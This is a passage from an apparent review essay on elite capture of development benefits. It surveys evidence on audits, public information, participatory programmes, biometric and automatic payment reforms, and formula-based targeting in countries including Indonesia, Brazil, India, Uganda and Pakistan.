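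These figures measure how much worse off people are under unchallenged chiefs, not how much the chiefs take. Land probably links the two. Chiefs with few rivals had more say over whether people could farm or sell a plot, especially people born elsewhere. A farmer who might lose a field has little reason to improve it, so the village may lose far more than the chief gains.

In a survey of village governments in rural Maharashtra, Anderson, Francois and Kotwal (2015, *Clientelism in Indian Villages*) found that a landowning minority kept its power and undermined policies that would have moved income to the poor majority, including the employment guarantee that threatened to raise farm wages. This happened even though elections were free and fairly counted, turnout was high, and the elected politicians were representative.

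A survey of who received government jobs could entirely miss what landowners gain by blocking a job guarantee. Suppose the guarantee would employ 50 of a district's 300 labourers, and farmers would then have to raise the daily wage from 100 rupees to 120 to attract the rest. By blocking the programme, landowners save 20 rupees a day on every labourer they hire, including the 250 who would not have taken a government job. The survey would show no landowners among the recipients, and a comparison like the Indonesian one might suggest that the elite had received less than its share.

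Low take-up can also look like a lack of interest. Anderson, Francois and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *One Kind of Democracy* that India's national job guarantee was designed to respond to demand. If few people ask for work, officials can conclude that few want it. To detect this kind of capture, researchers have to compare places where elites are strong with places where they are weak, but such places may differ in other ways too.

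### Why captured villages often trust their leaders

In Sierra Leone, people in chiefdoms with fewer ruling families respected the chief's authority more, even though they had less schooling and fewer assets. They also attended more community meetings, joined more groups and took part in more collective work. Mookherjee notes a similar pattern in India, where villagers in places with more unequal landholdings expressed more trust in their patrons.

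Dependence is the most plausible explanation. A labourer whose landlord gives him work, and helps when a child falls ill, has good reason to value the relationship, even if the landlord also keeps wages low. Acemoglu and colleagues add that where chiefs have few rivals, people put more effort into winning their favour. Someone who has done this for years would lose out if the chief were replaced. It may also be unwise to criticise such a chief to an interviewer, though we can't tell from the surveys how often people hold back.

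Acemoglu and colleagues believe that strong chiefs have taken over the village meetings and associations that might otherwise restrain them. One chief, asked whether he could influence votes in national elections, told them, "if I say left they go left". High attendance at his meetings would be poor evidence that villagers hold him to account.

All this makes opinion surveys a weak test of capture. In surveys across Africa that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 61 percent of people had considerable trust in traditional leaders, compared with 51 percent for local government officials. Some of those leaders may well deserve that trust, but we can't tell from the answers which ones do and which ones people trust because they have nowhere else to turn.

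In Tanzania, vouchers reached the poor better in villages where more people agreed that most people can be trusted.

### Aid money in offshore accounts

National elites can take aid money before it reaches a village. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2020) compared the dates of aid payments to highly aid-dependent countries with those countries' deposits in foreign banks. When aid arrived, deposits rose sharply in financial centres known for bank secrecy and private wealth management, but not in other financial centres. On average, the increase equalled about 7.5 percent of the aid, and the share tended to be higher in countries that received more aid relative to the size of their economy.

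A war or financial crisis could bring in aid and also drive the rich to move their savings abroad, so the timing alone doesn't prove that aid caused the deposits. Andersen and colleagues found that such events did not explain the pattern, and the result held when they used aid that donors had committed to in advance.

Secret accounts don't show who took the money or how. A contractor who earned an honest profit on an aid project might deposit it abroad, which would make 7.5 percent too high an estimate of theft. But the figure leaves out anything officials spent at home or put into property, so it could also be too low.

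### What separates high capture from low

These studies use such different measures that nobody can rank the countries precisely, but together they suggest some conditions under which elites take more.

One factor is unequal landownership. In Maharashtra, capture was greater where landownership was more concentrated. In Tanzania, the effect was in the same direction but modest. Pan and Christiaensen's estimates imply that the number of vouchers going to surveyed officials and committee members was about 0.3 higher in a fairly unequal village than in a fairly equal one, compared with a median of 2.4. Remoteness mattered more, adding about one voucher for every 20 kilometres from the nearest town.

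Land inequality probably matters most when it makes people dependent on large landowners. A large landowner who is also the main employer and lender can punish anyone who complains. An Indonesian hamlet head whose family is 9 percent richer than average has much less of this power. A Ugandan delivery agent didn't need this power, because BRAC provided its seeds and training to the village only through the agent.

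Competition among elites seems to help in Sierra Leone, but elections alone don't guarantee it. Elected committees favoured insiders in Tanzania and Thailand. In Indonesia, if anything, officials' families had a larger advantage where villagers elected the village head than where the government appointed one. Closer races can even make matters worse. Mookherjee cites research from Pakistan in which electing a member of an entrenched political family did more harm where competition was stronger. The researchers attribute this to clientelism, since insecure politicians have more reason to buy support with public money.

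The evidence is mixed on whether elites capture more of a benefit when it is more valuable. Indonesian leaders did not capture the conditional cash transfer, which was worth hundreds of dollars over six years, and an earlier experiment there with a single payment of about $3 gave the same result. But Alatas and colleagues cite a study of nine Ethiopian villages where political connections helped people get free food during a drought but not afterwards, when food was presumably less valuable.

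How much of a benefit elites take may depend more on how useful it is to them than on its cash value. Prosperous farmers can use cheap loans and half-price fertiliser on a larger scale than poor farmers can. A prosperous household would find it more embarrassing to claim a transfer meant for destitute families.

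## Do audits, public information and participation prevent capture?

Governments and donors have tried to limit what local elites take by auditing officials, telling the public where the money should go, and giving ordinary people more say in decisions. Audits have worked most consistently. Information has helped in some programmes and done nothing in others. Participatory programmes have produced useful wells and grain stores but have rarely reduced elites' control over decisions. Most of the studies measure missing money or undelivered payments, which are easier to observe than favouritism, so they may miss other ways that officials profit when they can no longer steal.

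### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

In 2003, hundreds of villages in Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money, typically about $8,800 per village, came from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. It received the money in three instalments, a version of the mechanism Platteau and Gaspart analysed, and had to account for each at an open meeting before getting the next. But usually only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults attended, and most of those who came belonged to the village elite.

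Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, used 608 of these villages to compare audits with participation. Before construction began, officials in a random group of villages learned that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. The auditors would also read out their findings at a public meeting.

In another random group of villages, which overlapped with the first, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, so a village head can normally fill a meeting with his supporters. Some villages also got anonymous comment forms, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the answers.

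To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken then compared what the road should have cost with what the village reported spending. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so he also built four short test roads to measure the loss without corruption.

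The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending from roughly 28 percent to just under 20 percent. After subtracting the auditors' costs, the burden of the extra taxes and the villagers' time, Olken estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, and nearly all the newcomers were ordinary villagers. Yet missing spending fell by no more than about 3 percentage points, a drop that could easily have been due to chance. Few meetings did anything about corruption. With comment forms, the share of meetings that took serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing an official, rose from about 2 percent to just under 4 percent.

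The comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points in villages where schools sent them home with the children. Where neighbourhood heads handed them out, the forms had no effect and the comments were more favourable. The heads, who were part of the local elite, had probably captured the monitoring by giving the forms to people who liked the project.

Audits also affected who got jobs on the road projects. The auditors inspected accounts and construction, but not hiring. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than similar relatives in unaudited villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. Only about 30 percent of all households had such work. Officials worried about an audit might have hired relatives because they trusted their relatives to work hard. But other well-connected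 villagers saw no clear increase. Olken therefore leans towards the view that nepotism partly replaced theft, which would mean that an audit can reduce one kind of capture while encouraging another.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Such problems may embarrass an official but are unlikely to lead to a conviction.

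### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spend a week or two in each municipality, checking how the mayor's administration has used federal money and whether the roads, schools and medicines it paid for exist. The government sends the results to prosecutors and the local legislature, and releases a summary online and to the media. In one town, auditors found that the government had paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment worth 600,000 reais.

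Because the order was random, auditors reached some municipalities before the 2004 local elections and others afterwards. Ferraz and Finan (2008) compared 373 first-term mayors across the two groups in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*. Among mayors with two corrupt violations, those whose reports came out before the election were 7 percentage points less likely to be re-elected. With three violations, the difference was almost 14 points.

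Local radio made voters' reactions stronger. In municipalities with one station, a report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Averaged over all mayors, the audits had no significant effect on re-election, because the good reports offset the bad ones. Voters apparently expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were worse than expected.

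Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tested whether the audits made later governments more honest. The lottery had picked some municipalities more than once, so within each round they compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Auditors found about 8 percent fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. An average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal transfers, and auditors found that about 30 percent of audited funds had been misused, so the reduction was worth roughly 355,000 reais a year.

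The Indonesian and Brazilian results measure different effects. Indonesian officials knew that auditors were coming, and missing money fell by 8 percentage points, over a quarter of the total missing. In Brazil, both groups faced the same chance of a new audit, so the 8 percent is only the lasting effect of an old one. In a separate experiment that Avis and colleagues describe, the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

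Fear of the courts seems to explain more of the audits' lasting effect than fear of voters. If voters were the main threat, audits should have worked better on first-term mayors, because Brazil's two-term limit gives second-term mayors less reason to care about the next election. Avis and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. They found that an audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by about 20 percent, and by 35 percent in municipalities with their own judicial district. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the threat of legal punishment accounts for 72 percent of the fall in corruption. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but the simpler comparisons support the same conclusion.

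In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour lowered corruption by 7.5 percent. In those without local media, neighbours' audits had no detectable effect. Mayors evidently revised their view of the risk when they heard about audits elsewhere.

The lottery's unpredictability may help. In Puerto Rico, where politicians knew the audit schedule, reports released just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect had disappeared by later audit rounds.

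### Phoning farmers to check on officials

Sending engineers or auditors to every village is expensive. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana tried a cheaper method when it began giving farmers 4,000 rupees (about $55) per acre before each growing season. Subdistrict agricultural officers had to get cheques to 5.7 million people before the monsoon. The state's agriculture commissioner told a randomly chosen quarter of the 498 officers that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers. The callers would ask whether and when the cheque had come and whether anyone had demanded a bribe, and the call centre would report the results to the officers' superiors.

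*Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) used bank records for every farmer in the state to measure how many cashed their cheques. Without monitoring, 83 percent did. Monitoring raised this by 1.3 percentage points, so about 17,800 more farmers got their money and the number who missed out fell by 7.8 percent. The share who had the money before the monsoon rose from 69 to over 71 percent. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered, less than the administrative costs of almost any anti-poverty programme with comparable data.

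The chance of being paid rose about twice as much for the smallest landowners as for the average farmer. There is no sign that officers concentrated on the 60 percent of farmers with listed phone numbers, the only ones the call centre could reach.

The announcement produced the whole effect, since officers had already delivered nearly 95 percent of the cheques they would ever deliver when the performance reports arrived. Officers faced no bonuses or formal penalties. Muralidharan and colleagues think that officers worked harder because their superiors and peers would see how they compared. If nothing ever happens to officers with poor results, the effect may wear off, and one season is too short to tell whether it does.

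This is weaker evidence about capture than the Indonesian and Brazilian studies provide. Each farmer's payment depended on how much land they had, so officers had little discretion to favour anyone, and some cheques surely went undelivered because of slowness rather than capture. Muralidharan and colleagues also stress that the state government wanted the programme to succeed, and a government that doesn't care who gets paid would have no reason to use a call centre.

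### Telling people what they are owed

The best-known case for public information comes from Uganda. The government gave primary schools a grant for each pupil to cover books and other supplies, but the money went through district officials, who kept most of it. Between 1991 and 1995, schools got only about 13 percent, and the typical school got nothing. Few parents or teachers knew the grant existed.

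After a 1996 survey exposed this, the government began publishing in newspapers how much it sent each district every month. By 2001, the average school was receiving 82 percent of its grant, up from 24 percent in 1995, according to Reinikka and Svensson's *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*. The economist Paul Collier later credited newspapers with the improvement and called scrutiny more effective than quadrupling aid.

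Reinikka and Svensson tested the newspapers' role by comparing schools at different distances from a place that sold them. Head teachers closer to one knew more about the grant formula and payment dates, and their schools recovered more of the money. Reinikka and Svensson estimated that improving a head teacher's knowledge by one standard deviation (roughly the gap between an average head and one in the top sixth) would raise the school's share by 44 percentage points.

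Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, argues that people had given the newspapers too much credit, because much else changed in Uganda in those years. The central government began paying each grant to districts into a separate account instead of sending a single lump sum. It also abolished school fees, which brought in 2.6 million more pupils and made education money a major political issue. Donors demanded audits and public notices, and made some of their aid conditional on most schools getting at least half of their non-wage money.

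The newspaper comparison leaves much of the average 58-point improvement unexplained, since schools with access to newspapers improved by only about 14 points more than schools without. The 14 points may understate the campaign's effect, because teachers talk to each other and a district official couldn't be sure which schools had read the figures. Reinikka and Svensson allowed for this in 2004 and attributed nearly 75 percent of the improvement to information. Svensson later told Hubbard that he and Reinikka had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind that figure.

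Hubbard also calculates that the amount stolen fell by only 12 percent after inflation, because the grant had grown so much. That figure makes the reforms look less effective than they were. Officials kept about 7 billion of the 39 billion shillings paid out in 2001. If they had still taken the same share as in 1995, they would have kept about 30 billion.

*Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, a replication study, confirms that the campaign reduced capture. It finds a positive effect on enrolment only with the more accurate measure that Reinikka and Svensson introduced in *The power of information in public services* (2011). It doesn't support their claim that pupils learned more. So the newspapers probably helped, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the change they caused.

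Information also failed to protect some schools. Hubbard cites reports that respected head teachers kept misusing the grants, often with district officials, and that in very poor communities officials could buy off people who might have complained. Abolishing fees may have weakened scrutiny too, since parents had less of their own money at stake.

An Indonesian experiment gives cleaner evidence because it randomised who got the information. In *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied a government programme that mailed cards to households eligible for subsidised rice. In villages where the cards were mailed, eligible households received 26 percent more subsidy and ineligible households received no less, so the gain came from reduced leakage. Cards that showed the official price worked better than cards that didn't. The effect was also larger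 when the government publicised who was eligible, probably because a village leader finds it harder to refuse someone when everybody knows what that person is due.

Telling voters how politicians have performed has been less successful. Metaketa, a coordinated set of trials in several countries, gave people nonpartisan information about incumbents before elections. In their 2019 joint analysis, Dunning and colleagues found no overall effect on how people voted. The Brazilian reports may have had more influence because they came from an official source, named specific frauds, and reached people through local radio and rival candidates, who had every reason to repeat them. One candidate showed the findings on a big screen in the town centre. A leaflet from researchers may attract too little attention to change votes.

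### Giving communities control

Participation has attracted far more money than audits or information. The World Bank alone spent about $85 billion on it in a decade, according to *Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao 2013). In community-driven development, a village committee typically manages the grant, while outside facilitators encourage women and poorer people to take part. Advocates hope that this experience will make village decisions more democratic even after the project ends.

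*Radical Decentralization* (Casey 2018) brought together the randomised trials. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much villages or households usually differ from each other. An effect of 0.2 is generally considered small. The last column describes how communities behaved when researchers later gave them a new decision to make.

| Country | Local public goods | Economic welfare | Later behaviour |
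|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 0.20 | 0.38 | No change |
| Afghanistan | 0.12 | 0.02 | Mixed |
| Liberia | −0.03 | 0.09 | Gave slightly more to a shared project |
| Congo | 0.01 | −0.09 | No change |
| Combined | 0.12 | 0.06 | – |

Communities can evidently build facilities. About 12 years after the programme began in Sierra Leone, which had the best results, participating villages were still nearly three times as likely as others to have a grain store. In Congo, the programme had no clear effect on either measure.

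The programmes did much less to change who makes decisions. In Sierra Leone, for every dollar of grants, the organisers spent another 63 cents on promoting inclusive and transparent decisions. Researchers then offered each village a choice between bags of salt and a crate of batteries, and watched how people decided. In villages outside the programme, about 20 women came to the meeting and two spoke, and villages that had been through the programme were no different.

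Congolese villages each got $1,000 to spend on almost any local project. Those that had taken part in an earlier programme were no more likely than the others to vote on how to use the money or to spread the benefits widely. Requiring equal numbers of men and women on some of that programme's committees had raised women's share of the seats from 31 to 47 percent, but it didn't affect which projects the committees chose.

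Casey thinks that villagers follow the new procedures while the donor requires them and then go back to the old ones. She also describes participation as a kind of tax on the poor, who give up working time for meetings. Mansuri and Rao distinguish participation that citizens organise themselves from participation that governments or donors induce. They argue that induced participation works best when an effective central government supports it and civic groups push from below.

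Some of these null results may have occurred because elites were taking little to begin with. In Sierra Leone, researchers gave every village in the study a large plastic sheet, which could be used to dry grain or patch somebody's roof, and came back unannounced several weeks later. Of the villages using the sheet, 86 percent put it to public use, whether or not they had been in the programme. There was little capture to prevent, at least of something so cheap and visible.

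Afghanistan had more capture, and the form of participation mattered there. In some villages, people chose projects by secret ballot, while in others a council decided after consulting villagers at a meeting. Voting reduced elite men's influence and placed projects farther from the headman's house.

The Afghan programme also shows that a new institution can make things worse when its authority is unclear. Researchers arranged for villages to distribute food aid. Where the new elected council was put in charge, it reached the poor better than customary leaders did, though it did no better on four other measures. Where nobody gave the council clear authority, embezzlement was worse than in villages without a council. Both the council and the customary leaders could claim a part in the distribution, and neither was clearly answerable for it.

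### Clinics and reserved seats

In an early and strikingly successful test of community monitoring of public services, Björkman and Svensson (2009) arranged for residents near Ugandan health clinics to learn how their clinic was performing and agree on improvements with its staff. Casey reports that care and people's health improved in both the short and long run, while a lighter version focused on participation did less. But Raffler and colleagues later tried a similar programme around 376 health centres, many more than in the original study, and found only a modest improvement in treatment and no effect on child mortality. The later study deserves more weight because it was larger, though clinics may also have had less room to improve by then.

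Reserved seats do more than meetings because they determine who holds office. On India's village councils, the reserved seats include leadership posts, which control substantial budgets. Casey notes that these quotas have done more for women's voice in politics than community-driven development has.

A different kind of leader doesn't always distribute benefits more fairly. In West Bengal, Bardhan, Mookherjee and a colleague (2010) found that villages received more benefits when the post of council head was reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes. But when it was reserved for women, lower-caste households got a smaller share and no other disadvantaged group gained. Bardhan and Mookherjee later developed a model of clientelism partly to explain these results. A woman new to politics may lack the networks her predecessors used to buy poor people's votes, in which case some of those people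 lose the benefits they were getting.

### Penalties and personal claims

Monitoring has mostly worked where officials had something to lose from a bad result. In Brazil, they risked prosecution. Village officials in Indonesia rarely faced prosecution, but they seem to have feared losing office. Olken's audits worked best where the village head was up for re-election within two years, and his estimates imply that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6 percent. In Telangana, the risk of looking bad to a superior was apparently enough.

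Two education programmes that Casey discusses fit the same explanation. In Kenya, parents on school committees learned to recruit contract teachers and monitor their performance, and got more influence over how the school was run. Nepotism in hiring fell, and pupils learned more. In India, villagers got information about their schools and tools for testing children's reading and arithmetic, but learning didn't improve. Helping to choose a teacher gives parents a power that testing children doesn't, but this isn't a clean test because the programmes differed in other ways too.

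It also helps when people know exactly what they are due. Olken's invitations to meetings had little effect overall, but they reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points while leaving the theft of materials unchanged. Officials often stole wages by persuading villagers to work for free and then billing the project for their labour. A worker who discovered this at a meeting could ask for his own pay, but someone who complained about thin gravel would have made an enemy for a benefit shared with everyone who used the road.

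Villagers' suspicions tracked overpriced materials and had almost no relation to missing wages, so they weren't better informed about wages than about materials. This suggests that information matters more when it gives someone a claim to pursue than when it only reveals wrongdoing. The Ugandan school grants and the Indonesian rice cards both gave people such a claim, because a school or a household could compare a stated amount with what had arrived. Most information about a politician's record gives voters no such claim.

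Neither condition guarantees success, and researchers have mostly identified them after seeing the results. A fifth of the Indonesian road money still went missing under audits, and some Ugandan schools knew what they were owed and didn't get it. To claim a benefit, people also need a rule that settles who should receive what, and a Malawian family that the chief passed over for food aid had no such rule to cite.

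## Do fixed rules and direct delivery work better than local discretion?

A government can take the choice of recipients away from local officials instead of watching them more closely. It publishes a rule for who qualifies and sends the money straight to those people. In several very large Asian programmes, reforms of this kind reduced theft or favouritism, sometimes by a lot. But identity checks in one Indian state cut off many people who were entitled to food, and formulas can't easily respond to an illness or a failed crop. Moving decisions to the capital also gives more power to whoever governs there.

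Mookherjee wants governments to use household surveys to build a proxy means test, apply it nationwide, and pay those who qualify through bank accounts or mobile phones tied to a biometric identity, such as a fingerprint. Local governments would keep control of roads, irrigation, health and education, which are harder to use for rewarding individual supporters. Rich countries already do roughly this. He thinks partial reforms achieve less, because officials who keep some discretion can still abuse it. He acknowledges that the key evidence comes from only two reforms, in Pakistan and Indonesia. Two earlier Indian reforms changed how money reached people but left local officials in charge of who got work.

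### Fingerprints and automatic payments in India

India's job guarantee promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual labour a year. Officials can steal from it in several ways. If a worker earns 100 rupees, the official who records attendance can report 150, pay the worker 90 and keep 60. He can also invent workers, or claim wages in the name of real people who did no work and never hear about it.

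The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to stop this with smartcards. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts with 19 million people adopted them. Banks and their contractors hired someone in each village, preferably a local woman unrelated to any village official, to pay out the money. To be paid, a worker put her card into a machine, which picked one of her ten fingers at random to scan and approved the payment if the print matched.

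Two years later, households in the smartcard areas earned 24 percent more from the job programme, although the government spent no more on it. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 percent, which implies a drop from about 31 percent of the money to 18 percent. Workers also got their wages six to ten days sooner. The reduction in leakage was worth $38.5 million a year, and the new system cost about $4 million.

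The state achieved this after converting only about half of payments to the new system. Payments became faster for everyone in converted villages, but leakage fell only among households with a card. This suggests that the fingerprint check reduced theft and the new paying agents reduced delays, though the researchers did not randomise who got a card within a village.

Bihar, a poorer state, changed an earlier step. Village councils there had received money in advance and accounted for it months later. When it ran out, two higher levels of officials had to approve any request for more, which often involved bargaining. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state to test automatic payments (*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, 2020). Under the new system, a council entered each worker's name and wages in a database, which triggered the transfer. Auditors could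 visit the named workers while they still remembered what they had done.

In an experiment covering 33 million people, spending fell by 24 percent under the reform, while a household survey found no drop in jobs or wages. Banerjee and colleagues also matched the programme's records against a census and found that the records listed 5 percent fewer one-worker households that seemed not to exist. Programme officials in the reform areas declared median wealth 14 percent lower than those in other areas. Their mean wealth was 10 percent lower, though this result is less certain. The reform could have backfired, because higher officials had been taking a share of what village officials stole. Removing them might have made stealing more profitable.

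Workers gained less from this reform than those in Andhra Pradesh did. The government kept the savings, and workers waited longer for their wages because nobody could pay them until the council had entered the data.

In both states, officials who stood to lose money resisted the reforms. Under intense pressure from them, Bihar's government ended the experiment after seven months. The only figures available then showed lower spending and later payments, so district officials could argue that the reform was destroying the programme. The household survey that contradicted their argument wasn't finished. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials passed on complaints about smartcards far more readily than praise, and the government nearly scrapped the cards in 2013. But 90 percent of the workers surveyed who had used the cards preferred them to the old system.

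The Bihar results later helped India's rural development ministry win approval for a similar national reform. The national reform cut wage spending by 19 percent, and the reduction lasted several years, so officials apparently didn't find an easy way around it.

Mookherjee points out that these reforms could reduce only theft by officials. They did nothing to stop an official from giving the jobs to his party's supporters, or a landowner from discouraging labourers from applying.

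### Replacing politicians' lists in Pakistan and village rice in Indonesia

In Pakistan, elected politicians originally chose which poor households would receive cash from the Benazir Income Support Programme. *Imposing institutions* (Haseeb and Vyborny, 2016) reports that households in the winning politicians' villages were three to five times as likely to benefit. Foreign donors then made a new selection system a condition of financial aid. The government built a national database of households' assets and replaced the politicians' lists with a proxy means test.

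In *Data, discretion and institutional capacity*, Haseeb and Vyborny (2020) compared households from the same village and clan as an election winner with similar households tied to a losing candidate. They found that favouritism fell after the reform and less money went to wealthy households. They estimate that the welfare benefits were seven times the cost of the reform. The cost, including the national survey, was less than 2 percent of what the programme paid out in 2016. Mookherjee adds that people's opinion of the programme improved most in constituencies that had backed the opposition, as one would expect if politicians had been passing those constituencies over.

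Local officials in Indonesia had been handing out subsidised rice. The government randomly chose when each of 105 districts would switch to electronic vouchers, which households could exchange for rice and eggs with private agents. In *Electronic Food Vouchers*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues found that targeted households received 46 percent more assistance under the new system, and that poverty fell by 20 percent among the poorest 15 percent of households.

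Mookherjee, who used an earlier version of the study, gives a figure of 45 percent for people who kept receiving benefits. That average excludes people who lost them, but he also reports that the vouchers went more narrowly to the poor, so most of the people dropped were probably less poor than those who stayed. Running the new system cost 4 percent of the benefits.

Elite capture is unlikely to explain most of the Indonesian gain. Officials' families had only a slight advantage in the rice programme, so much of the rice must have gone to ordinary households that didn't qualify. The reform also changed both the form of the benefit and who controlled it, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Pakistan provides better evidence that a formula reduces favouritism.

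### Identity checks that shut people out

Direct control went badly wrong in the Indian state of Jharkhand. India's public distribution system sells subsidised food to about 800 million people through local dealers. Jharkhand's dealers and officials once stole more than 80 percent of the grain, but by early 2017 leakage had fallen to about 20 percent, and at most 3 percent of ration cards were fake. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and colleagues attribute this progress to computerised records, wider coverage and better public knowledge of what people were due. None of these changes required the state to turn away people who qualified.

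Jharkhand then made people prove their identity with a fingerprint linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number, before they could collect their food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied this with a randomised experiment in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. On its own, the check didn't reduce leakage, and it kept some people from getting their food. Impersonation had been rare. Dealers mostly stole by giving households less than their full ration or by recording sales that never happened, and a fingerprint check doesn't stop a dealer from handing over 15 kilograms instead of 20.

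The state also cancelled ration cards that people hadn't linked to Aadhaar, calling them fake. The Wire reported that nearly 88 percent of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. The owners of unlinked cards tended to be poorer, less educated and from lower castes, and nobody had told them they would lose their cards.

In July 2017 the state began using the new electronic records to reduce each dealer's supply by the amount of grain the records showed he had left over. In the areas that had adopted the check first, the average dealer appeared to have about a month's worth, but many had already sold it illegally. Some told their customers that no food had arrived. In the first month an additional 1.6 million people in these areas got nothing, and over the whole episode about half of the cut in supplies came out of households' rations. The state suspended the policy within four months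 and brought it back the following year.

The researchers disagree about whether corruption fell, but neither side disputes that legitimate recipients were harmed. Muralidharan and his co-authors conclude that corruption did fall, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point. Drèze and his co-authors reply that the state only recovered some grain that dealers had stolen earlier, partly at the expense of the hungry, and call the whole effort "pain without gain". Muralidharan and his co-authors later defended their methods. Drèze has the stronger case on lasting benefits, since the effect on leakage had mostly faded after three months.

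Andhra Pradesh avoided this harm by keeping the fingerprint check optional. Workers without a card could still collect their wages after the agent checked their names against a paper list. This probably left some ghost workers on the rolls, but the researchers found no sign that vulnerable people lost out. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar now recommend offline alternatives wherever governments use biometric checks, and advise officials to care more about recipients' experience than about saving money.

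Bank transfers can exclude people too. Mookherjee cites an estimate that 23 percent of poor Indian women had no bank account in 2020, six years after the government began promoting cheap accounts. But a national system can include people whom a local one leaves out. When the pandemic began, many Indian migrants were stuck in cities without help because their benefits were tied to their home villages.

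### What local knowledge is worth

A government that replaces a village chief with a formula gives up whatever the chief knows. Suppose that 40 of a village's 100 households are in need and the government sends 40 food parcels. A formula based on housing and assets gets 28 of them to households in need. The chief, if he cared only about need, could get 34 there. But he sets aside *k* parcels for relatives, who are about as poor as everyone else, so only 40 percent of those parcels reach a household in need, instead of 85 percent. The total reaching households in need is then

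0.85 × (40 − *k*) + 0.4 × *k* = 34 − 0.45*k*.

The chief can give 13 parcels to relatives, about a third of the total, and still do slightly better than the formula. If none of his relatives were in need, he could give them only 7. If he knew less about his neighbours and could place at most 30 parcels correctly, the limit would be 5, even with relatives of average need. So the case for discretion depends at least as much on the chief's knowledge as on his honesty.

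Malawi's chiefs, who favoured relatives but also helped households hit by shocks, had mixed results by this standard. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson compared the households the chiefs chose with those a proxy means test would have selected. Both methods missed many poor households, and the chiefs made larger errors on average. But the formula would have given less to households that had just lost crops or cattle, because it relies on old survey data, which can't show such losses. The better method therefore depends on how much a government wants to protect people from sudden losses rather than help those who are always poor, as Mookherjee also concludes.

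*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), a field experiment in Indonesia that Mookherjee summarises, found that selection by community leaders and groups was about as accurate as a formula, the proxy means test. People were also more satisfied with community selection, and it worked no worse in unequal or remote villages, where one might expect more capture. Satisfaction matters because a programme that people consider unfair may not last, as Jharkhand's government discovered.

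But neighbours may know less about each other than supporters of local control assume. *How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2026) studies 300 households in central Java. An earlier version compared the community's beliefs about each household with the household's own report. Mookherjee reports that the correlation was 0.45 for the value of assets but only 0.16 for weekly consumption. Squaring these correlations shows that the community's beliefs could account for about 20 percent of the variation between households in assets and less than 3 percent in consumption. Even close neighbours who knew each other did poorly.

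This weakens the main argument for discretion, since a government can measure assets in a survey without a chief's help. But households may misreport their needs, so the true correlations could be higher. The Javanese and Malawian results are compatible, because a dead cow or a flooded field is easy to see, whereas a family that has started skipping meals may try to hide it.

Better data can also reduce the value of an intermediary's knowledge. In an experiment in Paraguay that Mookherjee describes, supervisors of agricultural advisers chose which of their staff should get a limited number of mobile phones. Their choices worked better than a lottery because they knew which advisers would benefit most, but a sophisticated formula based on the advisers' characteristics worked better still.

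Another option is to keep local discretion but give it to someone with a stake in the outcome. In West Bengal, researchers hired local agents to choose who received farm loans and paid them a commission that depended on repayment. Some agents were traders who already lent money to farmers, and the local government appointed the others. Borrowers took up and repaid the loans at similar rates under both kinds of agent, but farm incomes rose significantly only where traders chose the borrowers. The government's agents may have known less about farming or chosen borrowers for political reasons.

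### Discretion can move to another office

A formula limits only the decisions it covers. In West Bengal, higher officials decide how much money each village council gets, and the councils choose which households benefit. The state's finance commission had recommended setting the councils' budgets by a formula based on population, remoteness, literacy, hunger, occupations and caste. Mookherjee and Nath estimated that using this formula would have slightly reduced the share reaching the poor, and that changing the weights would have helped only a little. The formula's criteria were poor predictors of where poor people lived, and officials already had a political reason to send money to poor areas, where winning a vote took less money. This is evidence against a weak formula, and against replacing only the higher officials' discretion, since the village councils would still have chosen the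 households.

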